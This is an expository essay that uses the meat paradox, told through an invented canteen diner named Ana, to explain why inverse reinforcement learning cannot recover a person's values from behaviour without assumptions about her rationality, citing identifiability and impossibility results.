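# The meat paradox as a test case for inferring values from behavior when human rationality is unknown

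## Caring about animals, eating them, and learning values from choices

The meat paradox describes people who care about animals yet regularly eat meat. Psychologists have studied it since about 2010 as an everyday example of people acting against something they seem to believe. It is also a hard case for a value learner, a computer system that infers a person's values from what they do and say, because here their actions and words suggest different values.

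Ana, an invented person, says that animal suffering matters, and footage from inside farms upsets her. Her canteen at work offers a chicken dish and a plant-based dish every day at the same price, and she takes the chicken nine times out of ten. Her choices fit several explanations. She may not care much about animals, despite what she says. She may care but give in when she smells the chicken, or she may not know, or avoid finding out, how the birds live. Or she may have weighed the animals' suffering against the lunch she prefers and decided that the lunch matters more to her.

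*Don't Mind Meat?* (Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues, 2012) credits the name "meat paradox" to a short 2010 paper by Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian, *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*. That paper starts from the observation that people enjoy eating meat but disapprove of harming animals.

Psychologists have since used the term in two slightly different ways. Bastian and colleagues use it for the inconsistency between loving animals and enjoying meat. Buttlar and Pauer (2026), in *Disentangling the meat paradox*, tie it to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their commitment to eating meat contradicts their picture of themselves as moral. Only the first usage can apply to someone who feels no discomfort. The second also assumes that the person's concern for animals is real and that eating meat goes against it. A value learner has to find out whether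 both are true, so the first definition is the better starting point.

Still, 66.8 percent of meat eaters in a representative German survey cited by Buttlar and Pauer said they felt conflicted about eating meat. Buttlar and Pauer distinguish two kinds of conflict. Ambivalence is a conflict within one attitude, as when Ana likes how chicken tastes but dislikes how it got to her plate. Dissonance is a conflict between an attitude and a commitment, and it arises when she puts the chicken on her tray. Both are temporary, and a person feels them only when the two sides come to mind together. So Ana can be upset by a film on Tuesday evening and calm in the canteen on Wednesday, and her calm is weak evidence that she was never really upset.

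### How common the combination is

In June 2026 the Harris Poll surveyed 2,003 American adults, including 1,919 who ate meat. Of the meat eaters, 64 percent said they were concerned about the effect of their meat eating on animal welfare, or about six in ten of all the adults surveyed, according to Humane World for Animals' *New poll shows most Americans are willing to make a weekly meat-for-beans swap* (2026). The figure deserves some caution because the organisation, which paid for the poll, campaigns for animals and was promoting a weekly day of beans at the time. Telling a pollster that one is concerned also takes little effort. Slightly more of the meat eaters, 67 percent, said they were concerned about the effect of meat on their grocery bill.

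Far fewer people act on such a concern by giving up meat, and their share has barely changed in a generation. In Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026), a telephone poll not sponsored by a campaign group, 5 percent of American adults called themselves vegetarian, compared with 6 percent in 1999.

The USDA Economic Research Service's *Animal protein continues to be plentiful for U.S. consumers* puts the supply of beef, pork, chicken and turkey at 228.8 pounds per person for 2026, or about ten ounces a day, though supply only approximates what people eat. Chicken makes up 105.6 pounds of the total, more than any other meat, so Ana's lunch is a very ordinary one for an American.

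### What a value learner does

Three terms are enough to describe the inference.

A *policy* is the full rule for what a person does in each situation, including what they say. In the canteen, Ana's policy is to take chicken with probability 0.9 and the plant meal with probability 0.1. Her policy also covers what she tells a friend who asks about factory farms and how she reacts when the footage comes on. Her remark that animal suffering matters is therefore behavior too, and an explanation of Ana has to account for it as well as her lunches.

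A *reward function* represents what a person values in numbers. Ana's might add points for a tasty lunch and subtract points for a chicken's suffering. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay for the AI Alignment Forum's series on value learning, stress that human reward functions are never directly observed.

The *planner* links the reward function to the policy. It is whatever turns a person's values into actions, including their biases, false beliefs and lapses. A perfect planner would always pick the option with the highest reward, but human choices are also affected by things like forgetting and hunger. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the assumed link between reward function and policy a "behavioural model", and they remark that a complete account of it would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science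 and behavioural psychology.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behavior that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) goes the other way and infers the reward function that an agent pursues from its observed behavior. In the usual set-up, the researcher supplies a description of the situations and the available actions, a record of what the person did, and an assumption about the planner. The algorithm then takes each candidate reward function $R$ and works out how probable the record would be if $R$ were what the person valued. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for $R$:

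$$P(R \mid \text{record}) \propto P(R) \times P(\text{record} \mid R)$$

The first factor on the right is how plausible $R$ seemed beforehand. The second depends on the planner, because the probability of a choice under a set of values depends on how those values lead to choices.

Most IRL work assumes some form of noisy rationality, in which a person chooses better options more often and departs from this only through random error. Under that assumption, Ana's lunches can help distinguish between two candidate accounts of her values. In the first, chicken is enough better for her, all things considered, that she chooses it 90 percent of the time. In the second, the two dishes are worth exactly the same to her, so she chooses each half the time. If she eats ten lunches, nine with chicken, the first candidate gives that sequence a probability of $0.9^9 \times 0.1$, or about 0.039, and the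 second gives it $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001. Ten lunches therefore favor the first candidate by roughly forty to one, and a hundred in the same proportion would leave no reasonable doubt.

But this conclusion is beyond doubt only if we assume the planner. The calculation assumes noisy rationality at every step, so adding more lunches to it can't test that assumption. It also shows only that Ana prefers chicken to the plant meal overall. She might give animals no weight at all, or give them a good deal of weight and eating chicken even more.

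### Why learn from behavior at all

Given this, asking Ana might seem the simpler course, or writing down a sensible list of values by hand. Both have problems. Skalse and Abate point to a run of earlier work on how hard it is to specify by hand a reward function that reliably produces the intended behavior in a complex task. And asking gets the answer Ana already gives, that animal suffering matters, with no indication of how much it matters next to lunch. Economists have long preferred to read preferences off choices for this sort of reason, under the name of revealed preference, and Skalse and Abate note the kinship with IRL. A choice costs the chooser something, since she gives up the other dish, while a remark may cost her nothing. (A cheap remark can still be true, of course.)

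Behavior is also plentiful. Steinhardt and Evans contrast IRL with methods that need people to label examples one by one for each task. IRL can potentially learn from any record of human behavior, and they mention web logs, videos, history books and novels. They are interested in IRL because of a proposal, which they associate mainly with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that artificial agents much more powerful than any human should learn human values this way and then act on them. They think the approach is promising overall, but their essay is about where it goes wrong.

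They worry that even plentiful records can be lopsided. Internet companies hold short snapshots of very many people, or long records of one person's life online with the offline half missing. Similarly, the till at Ana's canteen might log two hundred of her lunches a year but would hold no trace of the evening with the farm footage. Someone who had only the till data would conclude that she likes chicken and see no paradox to explain.

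Their other worries concern the planner. Someone who wants coffee might walk to a café without knowing that it has closed. An IRL algorithm that assumes she knew the opening hours will infer that she wanted a walk. An observer who makes this assumption mistakes a lack of information for a preference, and could make the same mistake about Ana if she has never learned how the chickens in her canteen lived.

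Steinhardt and Evans also simulated procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, and she does it on the last day. They ran IRL on her choices with two different planners. The first was rational apart from random noise. After six days in which Alice relaxed, the algorithm with this planner assigned high probability to her caring less about finishing the task than about avoiding the tedium, because a rational agent would do the task on the first day or never. The second planner allowed for the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to the present, and with it the algorithm never assigned high probability to her not caring.

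Both runs used the same data. A person who sincerely means to eat less meat, but always puts off starting until next week, leaves a record much like Alice's first eight days. The simulation shows that an algorithm that doesn't allow for such people will confidently infer the wrong values for them, though it can't show that Ana is one of them.

### Why the answer matters for Ana

Skalse and Abate distinguish between imitating someone's behavior and understanding their preferences. An inferred reward function can help with imitation even if it doesn't match what the person truly wants, but it must match if the aim is to understand their preferences. The canteen manager ordering next week's chicken is in a similar position to the imitator, because he needs only the nine-in-ten figure and doesn't have to consider Ana's conscience.

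A system that plans Ana's meals is in the second position, because different explanations of her behavior call for opposite kinds of help. If she doesn't care about animals, a better chicken recipe helps her. If she cares but gives in to temptation, that recipe makes giving in easier, and a plant meal that is ready before she gets hungry would help instead. If she doesn't know how the chickens live, a few facts might help her more than either meal. If she has weighed the matter and decided to eat chicken, the recipe helps again, and chicken from a better farm might help more, but repeatedly offering her lentils would pester her about a decision she has already made.

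A wrong guess may also lead to behavior that seems to confirm it. Suppose the system infers that Ana is indifferent to animals and improves the chicken. She now chooses it at nineteen lunches out of twenty. Her choices now look like stronger evidence of indifference, though most of the change came from the better cooking.

The frequency of a person's choices is good data about what she does, but it takes a further assumption, which needs a defense, to say that the common choice shows her values and the rarer one is a mistake. The assumption sounds reasonable for vegetarians who lapse. Buttlar and Pauer cite a study of American vegetarians in which 51 percent said they had eaten meat since becoming vegetarian, some from craving and some under social pressure. Meat is the exception among their meals, and most of them would presumably describe it that way. For Ana, though, the same assumption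 would make a mistake of her one plant lunch in ten, the only lunch that agrees with what she says she believes.

### Two literatures

Two groups of researchers have worked on parts of this problem, mostly without reference to each other. Psychologists who study meat eating generally assume that people's concern for animals is real and ask how they live with the conflict. The most common explanation, according to *The Meat Paradox, Omnivore’s Akrasia, and Animal Ethics*, is cognitive dissonance, often aided by dissociation, in which people stop connecting the meat with the animal. A rival explanation is akrasia, the philosophical term for weakness of will, or acting against one's own judgement of what is best. This literature gives a value learner detailed evidence about the planner, specifically about what people avoid thinking of and when they lapse.

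Theorists of preference inference start instead with an abstract agent and ask what they could infer about its reward function from its behavior, given an assumption about its planner. Skalse and Abate work out how much ambiguity remains under the common assumptions, and how inaccurate an assumption can be before it makes the inferred values wrong. They also describe a 2018 paper by Armstrong and Mindermann that contains impossibility theorems for learning the reward function and the planner together from behavior alone.

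The papers that prove these theorems do not discuss meat, so applying the theorems to Ana is an extra step. It is a fairly short one, because the theorems concern any agent with a policy, a reward function and a planner, and Ana's choice between two lunches can be described in those terms without much difficulty. The psychologists' findings can't be put directly into the mathematics, however, because a questionnaire score for "feeling conflicted" is not a term in anyone's reward function.

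## Writing the rival explanations as models

A value learner can compare explanations of Ana's lunches only if each one predicts what she will do, so each must pair a reward function with a planner. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call such a pair "compatible" with a policy if the planner, applied to the reward function, produces exactly that policy. A *reading* of Ana is a pair of this kind. One short formula can express indifference, a deliberate trade-off, weak will and ignorance, with different numbers for each.

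### A formula for one lunch

Suppose that Ana chooses with noisy rationality. In the standard version of this assumption, the natural logarithm of the odds of chicken against the plant meal (the log-odds) equals the difference in how good the two dishes seem to her at that moment:

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{chicken})}{P(\text{plant meal})} = t - d \cdot w \cdot q$$

Ana's odds of choosing the chicken are nine to one, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, so any explanation of her choices must make the right-hand side equal about 2.2. If that side were zero, she would choose each dish half the time, and if it were negative, she would mostly choose the plant meal.

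The letters stand for the following:

- $t$ is the advantage of chicken in taste, price and habit. The canteen charges the same for both dishes, so for now only taste and habit count.
- $w$ is the weight Ana gives to the suffering behind a chicken lunch, when she feels it fully and knows all about it.
- $d$ is how much of that weight she feels at the moment of choice, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it).
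- $q$ is the harm she believes in, as a share of the true harm. If she thinks the birds suffer a fifth as much as they really do, $q$ is 0.2.

The weight $w$ describes what Ana values, so it belongs in her reward function, along with taste and price. Her planner contains $d$ and $q$, which describe how much that value affects what she puts on her tray. Habit is harder to place, because people have habits they would gladly lose, but it is simplest to begin by counting all of $t$ as something Ana values.

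### Four readings with the same lunches

If Ana is indifferent to animals, $w$ is 0 and the second term disappears. Her feelings at the counter and her beliefs about farms then make no difference, and she prefers the chicken by $t = 2.2$.

Under the weighed trade-off, $t$ is 3.2 and $w$, $d$ and $q$ are all 1. This Ana likes the chicken more than the indifferent Ana does. She knows how the birds live, has it in mind as she picks up her tray, and takes one point off the chicken for it, which leaves 2.2. She has made no mistake. *The Meat Paradox, Omnivore's Akrasia, and Animal Ethics* allows for such people, pointing out that many meat eaters believe they are following their reason or their feelings, and that there is nothing weak-willed or paradoxical about them.

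If the explanation is weak will, Ana's concern must be much larger. Here $t$ is again 3.2 but $w$ is 5, so the suffering matters more to her than the taste does. She knows the facts ($q = 1$), but at noon she feels only a fifth of her concern ($d = 0.2$). The second term is $0.2 \times 5 \times 1 = 1$, and the result is again 2.2.

*Veganism, Moral Motivation and False Consciousness* applies the philosopher Donald Davidson's definition of akrasia to people who eat meat. By this definition, someone acts against her better judgement when she does something intentionally, believes that an alternative is open to her, and judges that the alternative would be better, all things considered. Ana takes the chicken on purpose with the plant dish next to it, so she meets the first two conditions. The third is less clear, because if she hardly feels her concern at noon, she may still hold the judgement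 then, or it may have slipped her mind.

Philosophers have long disagreed about this. Aristotle compared the weak-willed person, whom desire pushes into acts he knows are wrong, to a drunk. Plato thought that people misjudge a near pleasure because it looks bigger than it is. Hyperbolic discounting in economics is similar to Plato's idea and gives extra weight to whatever comes immediately. A value of 0.2 for $d$ could represent any of these. All three place the fault in Ana's planner and leave her concern intact, which is enough here.

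Under ignorance, the values of $d$ and $q$ swap. Ana has the same large concern ($w = 5$) and feels all of it at the counter ($d = 1$), but she believes in only a fifth of the harm ($q = 0.2$), so the second term is again 1.

False beliefs can hide a person's values even more thoroughly. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand against a confident opponent, Bob, and calls his bet. She may want the money and infer from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that he probably will. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but they lead to the same move because Alice estimates her chances differently in each case.

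There is some evidence that people do underestimate the harm. AMSE's *Nicolas Treich*, a seminar notice from the Aix-Marseille School of Economics, summarises a survey in which 3,054 participants underestimated the suffering of farm animals, and did so more the more meat they ate. (A low $q$ could also absorb a belief that one purchase changes nothing, however badly the birds live.)

Many more than four readings fit Ana's lunches. The lunches fix only the value of $t - d \cdot w \cdot q$, so with $t$ at 3.2, any values of $d$, $w$ and $q$ that multiply to 1 fit equally well. For example, Ana would eat exactly the same lunches if she cared twice as much ($w = 10$), felt half of it and believed in a fifth of the harm.

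### What would serve Ana

To help Ana, a system has to estimate what she would choose if she felt her full concern and knew the full harm. In the formula, this means setting $d$ and $q$ to 1, which leaves $t - w$.

| Reading | $t$ | $w$ | $d$ | $q$ | Log-odds of chicken now | With $d$ and $q$ at 1 | Better lunch for Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | 2.2 | 0 | any | any | 2.2 | 2.2 | Chicken |
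| Weighed trade-off | 3.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | Chicken |
| Weak will | 3.2 | 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 2.2 | −1.8 | Plant meal |
| Ignorance | 3.2 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.2 | −1.8 | Plant meal |

Chicken is better for Ana by 2.2 points if she is indifferent or has weighed the matter, and worse by 1.8 points if she is weak-willed or ignorant. In the second case, without the weakness or ignorance but with the ordinary random error, she would choose chicken about 14 percent of the time (log-odds of −1.8) instead of 90 percent. The explanations all fit her past lunches equally well, but they differ on which of those lunches were good for her.

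Weak will and ignorance lead to the same recommendation, but they call for different help. Facts can't raise the weak-willed Ana's $q$, which is already 1, and ordering before she is hungry can't raise the ignorant Ana's $d$, which is also already 1. This difference makes it possible to design tests that change $d$ or $q$ separately.

Two choices in this calculation are open to challenge. The first is counting habit as a value. Suppose 2.5 of the 3.2 points in the weighed trade-off were habit that Ana would be glad to lose. Her real liking for chicken would then be worth only 0.7 points, less than the 1 point she gives to the suffering, so the plant meal would be slightly better for her.

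The other is the decision to treat $d = 1$ as the standard. A skeptic could say that Ana judges her concerns correctly at lunch and that the evening film distorts her judgment by making a concern worth 1 point feel like 5. The system would then have no lapse to correct. Ana's lunches can't show whether the skeptic is right, because he agrees about what she chooses at all of them.

### What Ana says is behavior too

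Each reading also has to explain Ana's remark that animal suffering matters. If her behavior reflects a weighed trade-off, weak will or ignorance, the remark can be sincere, because she does care. If she is indifferent, she must have made it for another reason, most obviously politeness or the wish to look good to others or to herself.

Some models of speech explicitly include such motives. *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2020) treats a polite remark as a compromise among three goals: to convey information, to be kind, and to present oneself in a good light. The model predicted people's choice of words in socially sensitive situations with high accuracy, and did better than versions with fewer goals.

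*The alignment model of indirect communication* gives a simpler version with two goals, and an example in which Alex asks how his poem was and Bo answers that it was not bad. The value to the speaker of an utterance $u$, when the truth is $s$, is

$$U(u, s, \gamma) = \gamma \, U_{\text{informative}}(u, s) + (1 - \gamma) \, U_{\text{social}}(u, s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight that the speaker puts on being informative, and the social part measures how much the words please the listener.

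Now suppose a friend asks Ana whether she minds how farm animals live. She can answer that it matters to her or that she doesn't really mind. Say the true answer scores 3 points higher than the false one for informing the friend, and "it matters" scores 6 points higher than the alternative for pleasing him. If Ana cares and wants only to inform ($\gamma = 1$), the log-odds of her saying that it matters are 3. If she doesn't care and puts a third of the weight on informing and two thirds on pleasing, the log-odds are $\frac{1}{3} \times (-3) + \frac{2}{3} \times 6$, which is also 3. In both cases she says "it matters" about 95 percent of the time.

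So Ana's speech poses the same problem as her lunches. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) describes work in which a model of this kind could infer a speaker's likely goals from a remark if it also had the truth, or the likely truth if it also had the goals. The value learner has only Ana's remark. The polite-speech models also deal mostly with feedback on someone else's work, so applying them to what a person says about her own values takes an extra step.

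The friend cannot settle the question by asking her whether she means it. *Normative assumptions*, an essay on how a system might use people's own answers, points out that any reply would be another statement, and that a person who misleads others about her values can also mislead them about her honesty. If someone else judges her sincerity, his own biases affect the judgment. *Learning (meta-)preferences* concludes that when what people say conflicts with what they choose, a value learner could legitimately take either as the true preference, depending on its model of human rationality.

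The remark is still some evidence of what Ana values. If most people who say such things in private to close friends mean them, Ana probably does too. But that premise is about how people use speech, and the value learner needs a source for it. Even a sincere "it matters" is true at both $w = 1$ and $w = 5$, and the better lunch for Ana differs between the two.

Her reaction to the farm footage raises a similar difficulty. If she is indifferent, her distress can't be concern for the birds, but it might be squeamishness, like that of people who can't watch an operation they approve of. The weighed trade-off and weak will both easily explain her distress. Ignorance fits less easily, because the film gave her a chance to learn how the birds live. If she still believes the harm is only a fifth of what it is, perhaps she thinks the film shows an unusually bad farm and the canteen buys from a better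 one, which she may have a reason to want to believe.

### When a person would rather not know

*Motivated ignorance* means avoiding information because knowing it would make a desired choice uncomfortable. It is a mixed case because Ana's belief is false, as in plain ignorance, but her wishes help keep it false.

Leach, Piazza and colleagues (2022), in *Unpalatable truths*, use a similar but measurable idea. They call avoidance strategic if people avoid information that challenges meat eating but don't avoid similar information that doesn't, such as facts about the minds of dogs. They don't assume that people do this deliberately or that they don't. Among 311 British meat eaters, those more committed to eating meat tended to have a stronger wish not to know about the sentience of food animals. The correlation was modest (0.26), so plenty of committed meat eaters have no such wish. Hestermann,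 Le Yaouanq and Treich (2020), in *An economic model of the meat paradox*, cite an Oklahoma survey in which about a third of 1,000 respondents preferred looking at a blank screen to learning how farmers raise pigs. A substantial fraction said they did so to avoid feeling guilty when they next bought meat.

Hestermann and colleagues explain how a person could come to deny what she has heard. In their model, someone who eats an amount $c$ of meat at price $p$ gets

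$$U(c) - pc - \omega \tilde{x} c$$

The first two terms are the pleasure of the meat and its cost. The last term is guilt, where $\omega$ is how much she cares about the animals' suffering and $\tilde{x}$ is how bad she believes it is. These correspond to Ana's $w$ and $q$. She also incurs a psychological penalty $k$ whenever she deceives herself, so in effect she values three things: meat, animal welfare and reliable knowledge.

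The model then treats the person as two selves who play a game. The earlier self learns something about the animals, and either passes it on truthfully or incurs a penalty of $k$ to pass on good news in place of bad. The later self forms a belief from what she receives, allowing for her earlier self's habit of hiding bad news, and decides how much meat to eat.

Denial also depends on assuming that the earlier self cares about how guilty the later self will feel, and not about how much the animals really suffer. If she cared about the real suffering, it would always be best to pass on the truth.

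A simplified version of Ana's case shows when denial benefits her. Suppose $t = 3.2$ and $w = 5$, there is no random error, and the plant meal is worth 0. One evening a film will bring either bad news, that the harm is as great as it could be ($q = 1$), or good news, that there is none ($q = 0$). Ana thinks bad news has a 20 percent chance, so her expected $q$ before the film is 0.2.

Suppose the news is bad. If she accepts it, chicken is worth $3.2 - 5 = -1.8$, so she eats the plant meal and gets 0. If she always replaces bad news with a memory of good news, that memory is uninformative at lunch, and she returns to her original estimate of 0.2. Chicken is then worth $3.2 - 1 = 2.2$, so denial gains her 2.2 points, minus a penalty of $k$.

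When $k$ is below 2.2, Ana therefore denies bad news every time. If she never denied bad news, she could trust her memory of good news completely, and a single denial would give her a guiltless lunch worth 3.2. She therefore accepts bad news every time only if $k$ is above 3.2. When $k$ is between 2.2 and 3.2, she sometimes accepts bad news and sometimes denies it.

The same numbers explain why someone would choose the blank screen over the film. A habitual denier ends up believing 0.2 whether or not she watches, but watching carries a 20 percent chance of incurring $k$, so she is better off not watching. An honest Ana gains from the film because it has an 80 percent chance of letting her enjoy a lunch worth 3.2 with a clear conscience. Her average payoff is 2.56 if she watches and 2.2 if she doesn't.

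This is a problem for a system meant to help Ana by giving her facts. If she is ignorant of the facts, learning them changes what she eats for lunch, but if she is in denial, they cause her some discomfort and she eats the chicken anyway.

Her belief also depends on the price of meat, so the system can't measure it once and treat it as fixed. With $k = 1.5$, Ana denies the bad news at $t = 3.2$. If a price rise brought $t$ down to 1.2, even a guiltless chicken lunch would be worth only 1.2 to her, so denial would no longer be worthwhile and she would accept the truth about the birds. Hestermann and colleagues derive the same effect in their full model, where a higher price reduces meat eating both directly and by making people more realistic about animals. Treich's *An Economic Model of the Meat Paradox* (2025) has since used the framework to examine meat taxes.

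In an extension of the model, the person also minds the suffering that others cause and learns from what they eat. If Ana's colleagues all suppress the bad news and eat chicken, she learns nothing about the birds from what they eat, and she has more suffering to avoid thinking about. In a large enough group, either widespread denial or widespread honesty can sustain itself.

Stronger concern doesn't always make a person more honest with herself. It reduces the gain from denial for someone who would give up chicken on hearing the truth, but increases it for someone who would keep eating chicken. Suppose a colleague of Ana's loves chicken so much that his $t$ is 8. With $w = 5$, he would eat it even at $q = 1$, for a value of 3. Believing 0.2 gives him 7, so denial is worth 4 points to him. If his concern rises to 6, denial is worth 4.8. He deceives himself because he cares, yet correcting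 his belief would not change which lunch is better for him. So avoiding the facts is not by itself evidence that a person is eating the wrong lunch.

It is uncertain how much of the ignorance about farm animals has this origin. Hestermann and colleagues concede that vegetarians and meat eaters might hold different beliefs only because they have come across different information. They put more weight on experiments that shift beliefs without giving people any real evidence. In one experiment, people read about an unfamiliar animal, a tree kangaroo, and thought it less capable of suffering if the description presented it as food. These readers did not eat tree kangaroo themselves, though, so the result fits a general habit of thinking less of food animals at least as well as it fits a wish to defend what one eats.

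The model also makes it harder to say what would serve Ana. Setting $q$ to 1 seemed natural when she was merely misinformed. But in this model $w$ measures her dislike of feeling guilty, and if she wants only to avoid guilt, a comfortable false belief serves her well. Hestermann and colleagues face the same difficulty when they ask what a government should do. A government that judges people's welfare by the beliefs they hold has no reason to correct someone who has chosen her beliefs and meals to suit herself, at least while her eating affects no one else, but it does have a reason if it counts the animals' true condition. The chicken is worth 2.2 points to Ana under the belief she holds at lunch, but under the facts it leaves her 1.8 points worse off, provided she cares about the birds themselves and not only about her own peace of mind.

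## Checking whether more observation or a simpler explanation can decide

Four readings of Ana fit the lunches she has eaten so far, so the obvious next step is to watch her eat more of them. Bayes' rule shows when this helps. For any two readings $A$ and $B$,

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{record})}{P(B \mid \text{record})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\text{record} \mid A)}{P(\text{record} \mid B)}$$

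The last fraction is the Bayes factor, and it is the only term on the right-hand side that depends on what Ana does. Suppose a value learner starts with odds of two to one for weak will over indifference. Both readings make chicken 90 percent likely at every lunch, so the Bayes factor is 1 and the odds are still two to one after ten lunches or ten thousand. More lunches help only when the readings predict different frequencies.

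Stuart Armstrong's essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this situation with a joke theory in physics, in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could favor general relativity over the angel theory, but nobody needs one, because an engineer would get the same predictions from either. Two readings of Ana can also predict the same lunches, but a system acting on them would serve her chicken if it took her to be indifferent and the plant meal if it took her to be weak-willed.

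A comment under the essay gives a more extreme example. People who try heroin tend to behave afterwards as if they want it. A system could infer that everyone wants heroin and that people who have never tried it are making a mistake. With a suitable account of human error, this explanation would predict people's behavior as well as the ordinary one does.

### Why behavior can leave values open

Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because a reward function has no natural units. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a perfectly rational agent behaves the same in every environment if we multiply all its rewards by a positive number or add the same amount to each. Four situations worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points could equally be worth 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. For someone who chooses with random error, like Ana, the best lunch also stays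 the same, but the size of the error has to change along with the units to predict the same choices.

Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability. They also apply the term to agents that get the same reward whatever they do. Any behavior is optimal for such an agent, so no experiment can rule out that an agent values nothing. An algorithm that always recognized these agents would have to get others wrong, since an agent that values nothing may act just like one that values something. Amin and Singh therefore require an algorithm to be right only about agents whose reward varies.

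A more serious gap arises when an observer sees the agent in too few environments. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square $x$. Only $x$ may be rewarding, or another square on the way, $y$, may also have value. The observer can find out by moving the walls. In a new maze, the agent goes to $y$ when $x$ is at least eleven steps away and $y$ is at most four, which shows that $y$ has value and gives some idea of how much.

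If the experimenter can arrange the environment freely, a few experiments are enough. Amin and Singh's procedure first has the agent choose between pairs of situations. One experiment can test many pairs at once and halve the list of candidates for the best situation, so six experiments find the best of 64. A similar search finds the worst. The agent then chooses between staying in a given situation for certain and a gamble between the worst and the best. Suppose Ana's best lunch is the chicken, worth 1, and her worst is a dry cracker, worth 0. If she would swap a guaranteed plant meal for the gamble only if the chance of the cracker is below 30 percent, the plant meal is worth 0.7. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations and of the precision required.

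Relying on one environment can lead to large errors. Amin and Singh simulated agents on a grid of a hundred squares, where one square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Even the best of the many single-environment methods they tried was off by more than 5 points, on average, on the square it got most wrong.

Even if we assume Ana is noisily rational, her behavior can leave her rewards partly undetermined when her choices have later consequences. Suppose we add to any reward function for her a bonus for going in at the canteen door and an equal penalty for leaving (adjusted for any discounting of the future). She always leaves, so the two cancel and her behavior doesn't change. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that no amount of observation can detect such additions if the environment stays the same. But on a day when the door is stuck,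 someone who gets the bonus just for pushing at it would keep pushing, while someone without the bonus would eat elsewhere. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a proof that two environments are enough to determine the rewards up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in them. They also point out that some predictions about new situations are reliable even when the rewards remain partly undetermined.

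Concern for others creates a similar ambiguity. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) tries to separate what agents want for themselves from what they want for one another. An observer can't do this without seeing the agents in several groups, even if the observer already knows how altruistic each agent is.

Whether these solutions work depends on what the observer assumes about the agent. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent that is still learning, and whose average shortfall from the best behavior shrinks toward zero. In general, its behavior reveals only which action it prefers in each situation. Assuming noisy rationality lets the observer estimate the rewards, with a known limit on the error. But noisy rationality describes human limits poorly, as the paper acknowledges, because a perfectly noisy-rational agent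 has to know exactly what each option is worth.

Armstrong and Mindermann add another source of ambiguity that arises when nobody knows how rational the person is. Observing the person in more environments does not necessarily remove it. Suppose the canteen starts taking orders at nine in the morning as well as at noon, and Ana picks the plant meal 86 percent of the time when she orders early. The weak-will reading easily explains this new information. With $t = 3.2$ and $w = 5$, she feels all her concern in the morning ($d = 1$, log-odds of −1.8) and a fifth of it at noon ($d = 0.2$, log-odds of 2.2).

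But the skeptic who thinks that films make Ana overreact can explain it too. He sets $w$ at 1 and lets $d$ rise above 1. On his account, she judges her concern correctly at noon ($d = 1$) and feels five times too much of it in the morning ($d = 5$). The product of $d$ and $w$ is unchanged at both hours, so his predictions are too. He can do the same for every situation Ana will meet, by dividing the first account's $w$ by five and multiplying its $d$ by five. The two accounts therefore predict the same policy, but the plant meal is better for her by 1.8 points on the first account, and the chicken is better by 2.2 points on the second.

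### Any values can fit any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann prove a much more general version of this. They assume the value learner already has the person's whole policy and can predict every action perfectly, so more observation would add no information. In their notation, a planner $p$ turns a reward function $R$ into the policy $p(R)$, and the learner has to find the right pair $(p, R)$ among all the pairs compatible with that policy.

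Their first theorem has two parts. For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that $p(R) = \pi$. And for any planner that can produce $\pi$, there is a reward function from which it produces $\pi$. The first part holds because $p$ can ignore the reward function and always return $\pi$. The second is true by definition, since a planner that can produce $\pi$ must do so from some reward function.

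So Ana might value the suffering of chickens for its own sake, or the number of peas on her plate, and there would be a planner that turns these values into her actual lunches. Her behavior rules out some planners, namely those that could never lead to it, but it doesn't rule out a single reward function. In terms of Bayes' rule, the probability of Ana's behavior given her values is an average over planners,

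$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p)$$

and it has no definite value until someone supplies $P(p)$, the probability of each planner. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is, unless one adds a further assumption.

One might hope to act well despite not knowing the values, by choosing a cautious course that is never very bad. For a system that follows policy $\pi$ when the true reward function is $R$, the regret is $\text{Reg}(\pi, R) = V^*_R - V^\pi_R$, the value of the best possible course minus the value of the one it took. Armstrong and Mindermann take over a bound on this quantity:

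$$\max_{R} \text{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \text{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

Whatever the system does, there is some reward function for which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose in the worst case. For example, suppose it serves Ana ten lunches, and either chicken is worth 1 point and the plant meal 0, or the other way round. If it serves chicken $c$ times, it loses $10 - c$ points in the first case and $c$ in the second. The larger of the two is at least 5, and the worst possible plan loses 10. Serving each dish five times limits the loss to 5, which is the best the system can guarantee.

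In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt and colleagues proved the bound for agents whose reward signal may be false. Their proof works like the example of the lunches. For every true reward function with values between 0 and 1, there is an opposite one, 1 minus that reward, and a matching form of corruption that makes the two look identical to the agent. The agent's total scores in the two worlds always add up to the same number, so it can gain in one only by losing in the other. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the planner distorts the evidence about the reward, as the corruption does here.

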